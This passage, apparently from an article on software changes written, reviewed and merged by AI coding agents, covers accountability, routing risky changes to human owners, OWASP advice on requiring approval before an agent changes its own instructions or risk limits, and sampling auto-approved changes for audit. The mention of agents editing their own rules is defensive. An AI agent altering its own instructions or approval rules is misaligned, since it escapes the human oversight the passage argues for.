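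Responsibility for a harmful change also becomes less clear. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. In its survey, LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Nearly half (48%) named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it, though neither person necessarily chose the rule that let the change through.

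A simple rule can send the right changes to people. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rights, database structure and interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. This would catch the retry rule without a risk score. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the faults each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must get human review until their record improves.

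Changes to the rules themselves also need a human reviewer. OWASP advises teams to treat the files that instruct coding agents as security-critical, and to require explicit approval before an agent changes its own instructions. The same should apply to risk limits, lists of trusted agents and StrongDM's scenarios, since one edit to any of these can affect thousands of later changes.

Whoever sets the rules also needs to find out when the rules are wrong. A team could send a random 1% of its automatically approved changes to a careful human reviewer. For RADAR's 331,720 merged changes, that would have meant about 3,300 reviews, or 1,650 hours at half an hour each. Counting the faults that reach customers would also help, but only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations do this, while 30% said theirs track AI token use.
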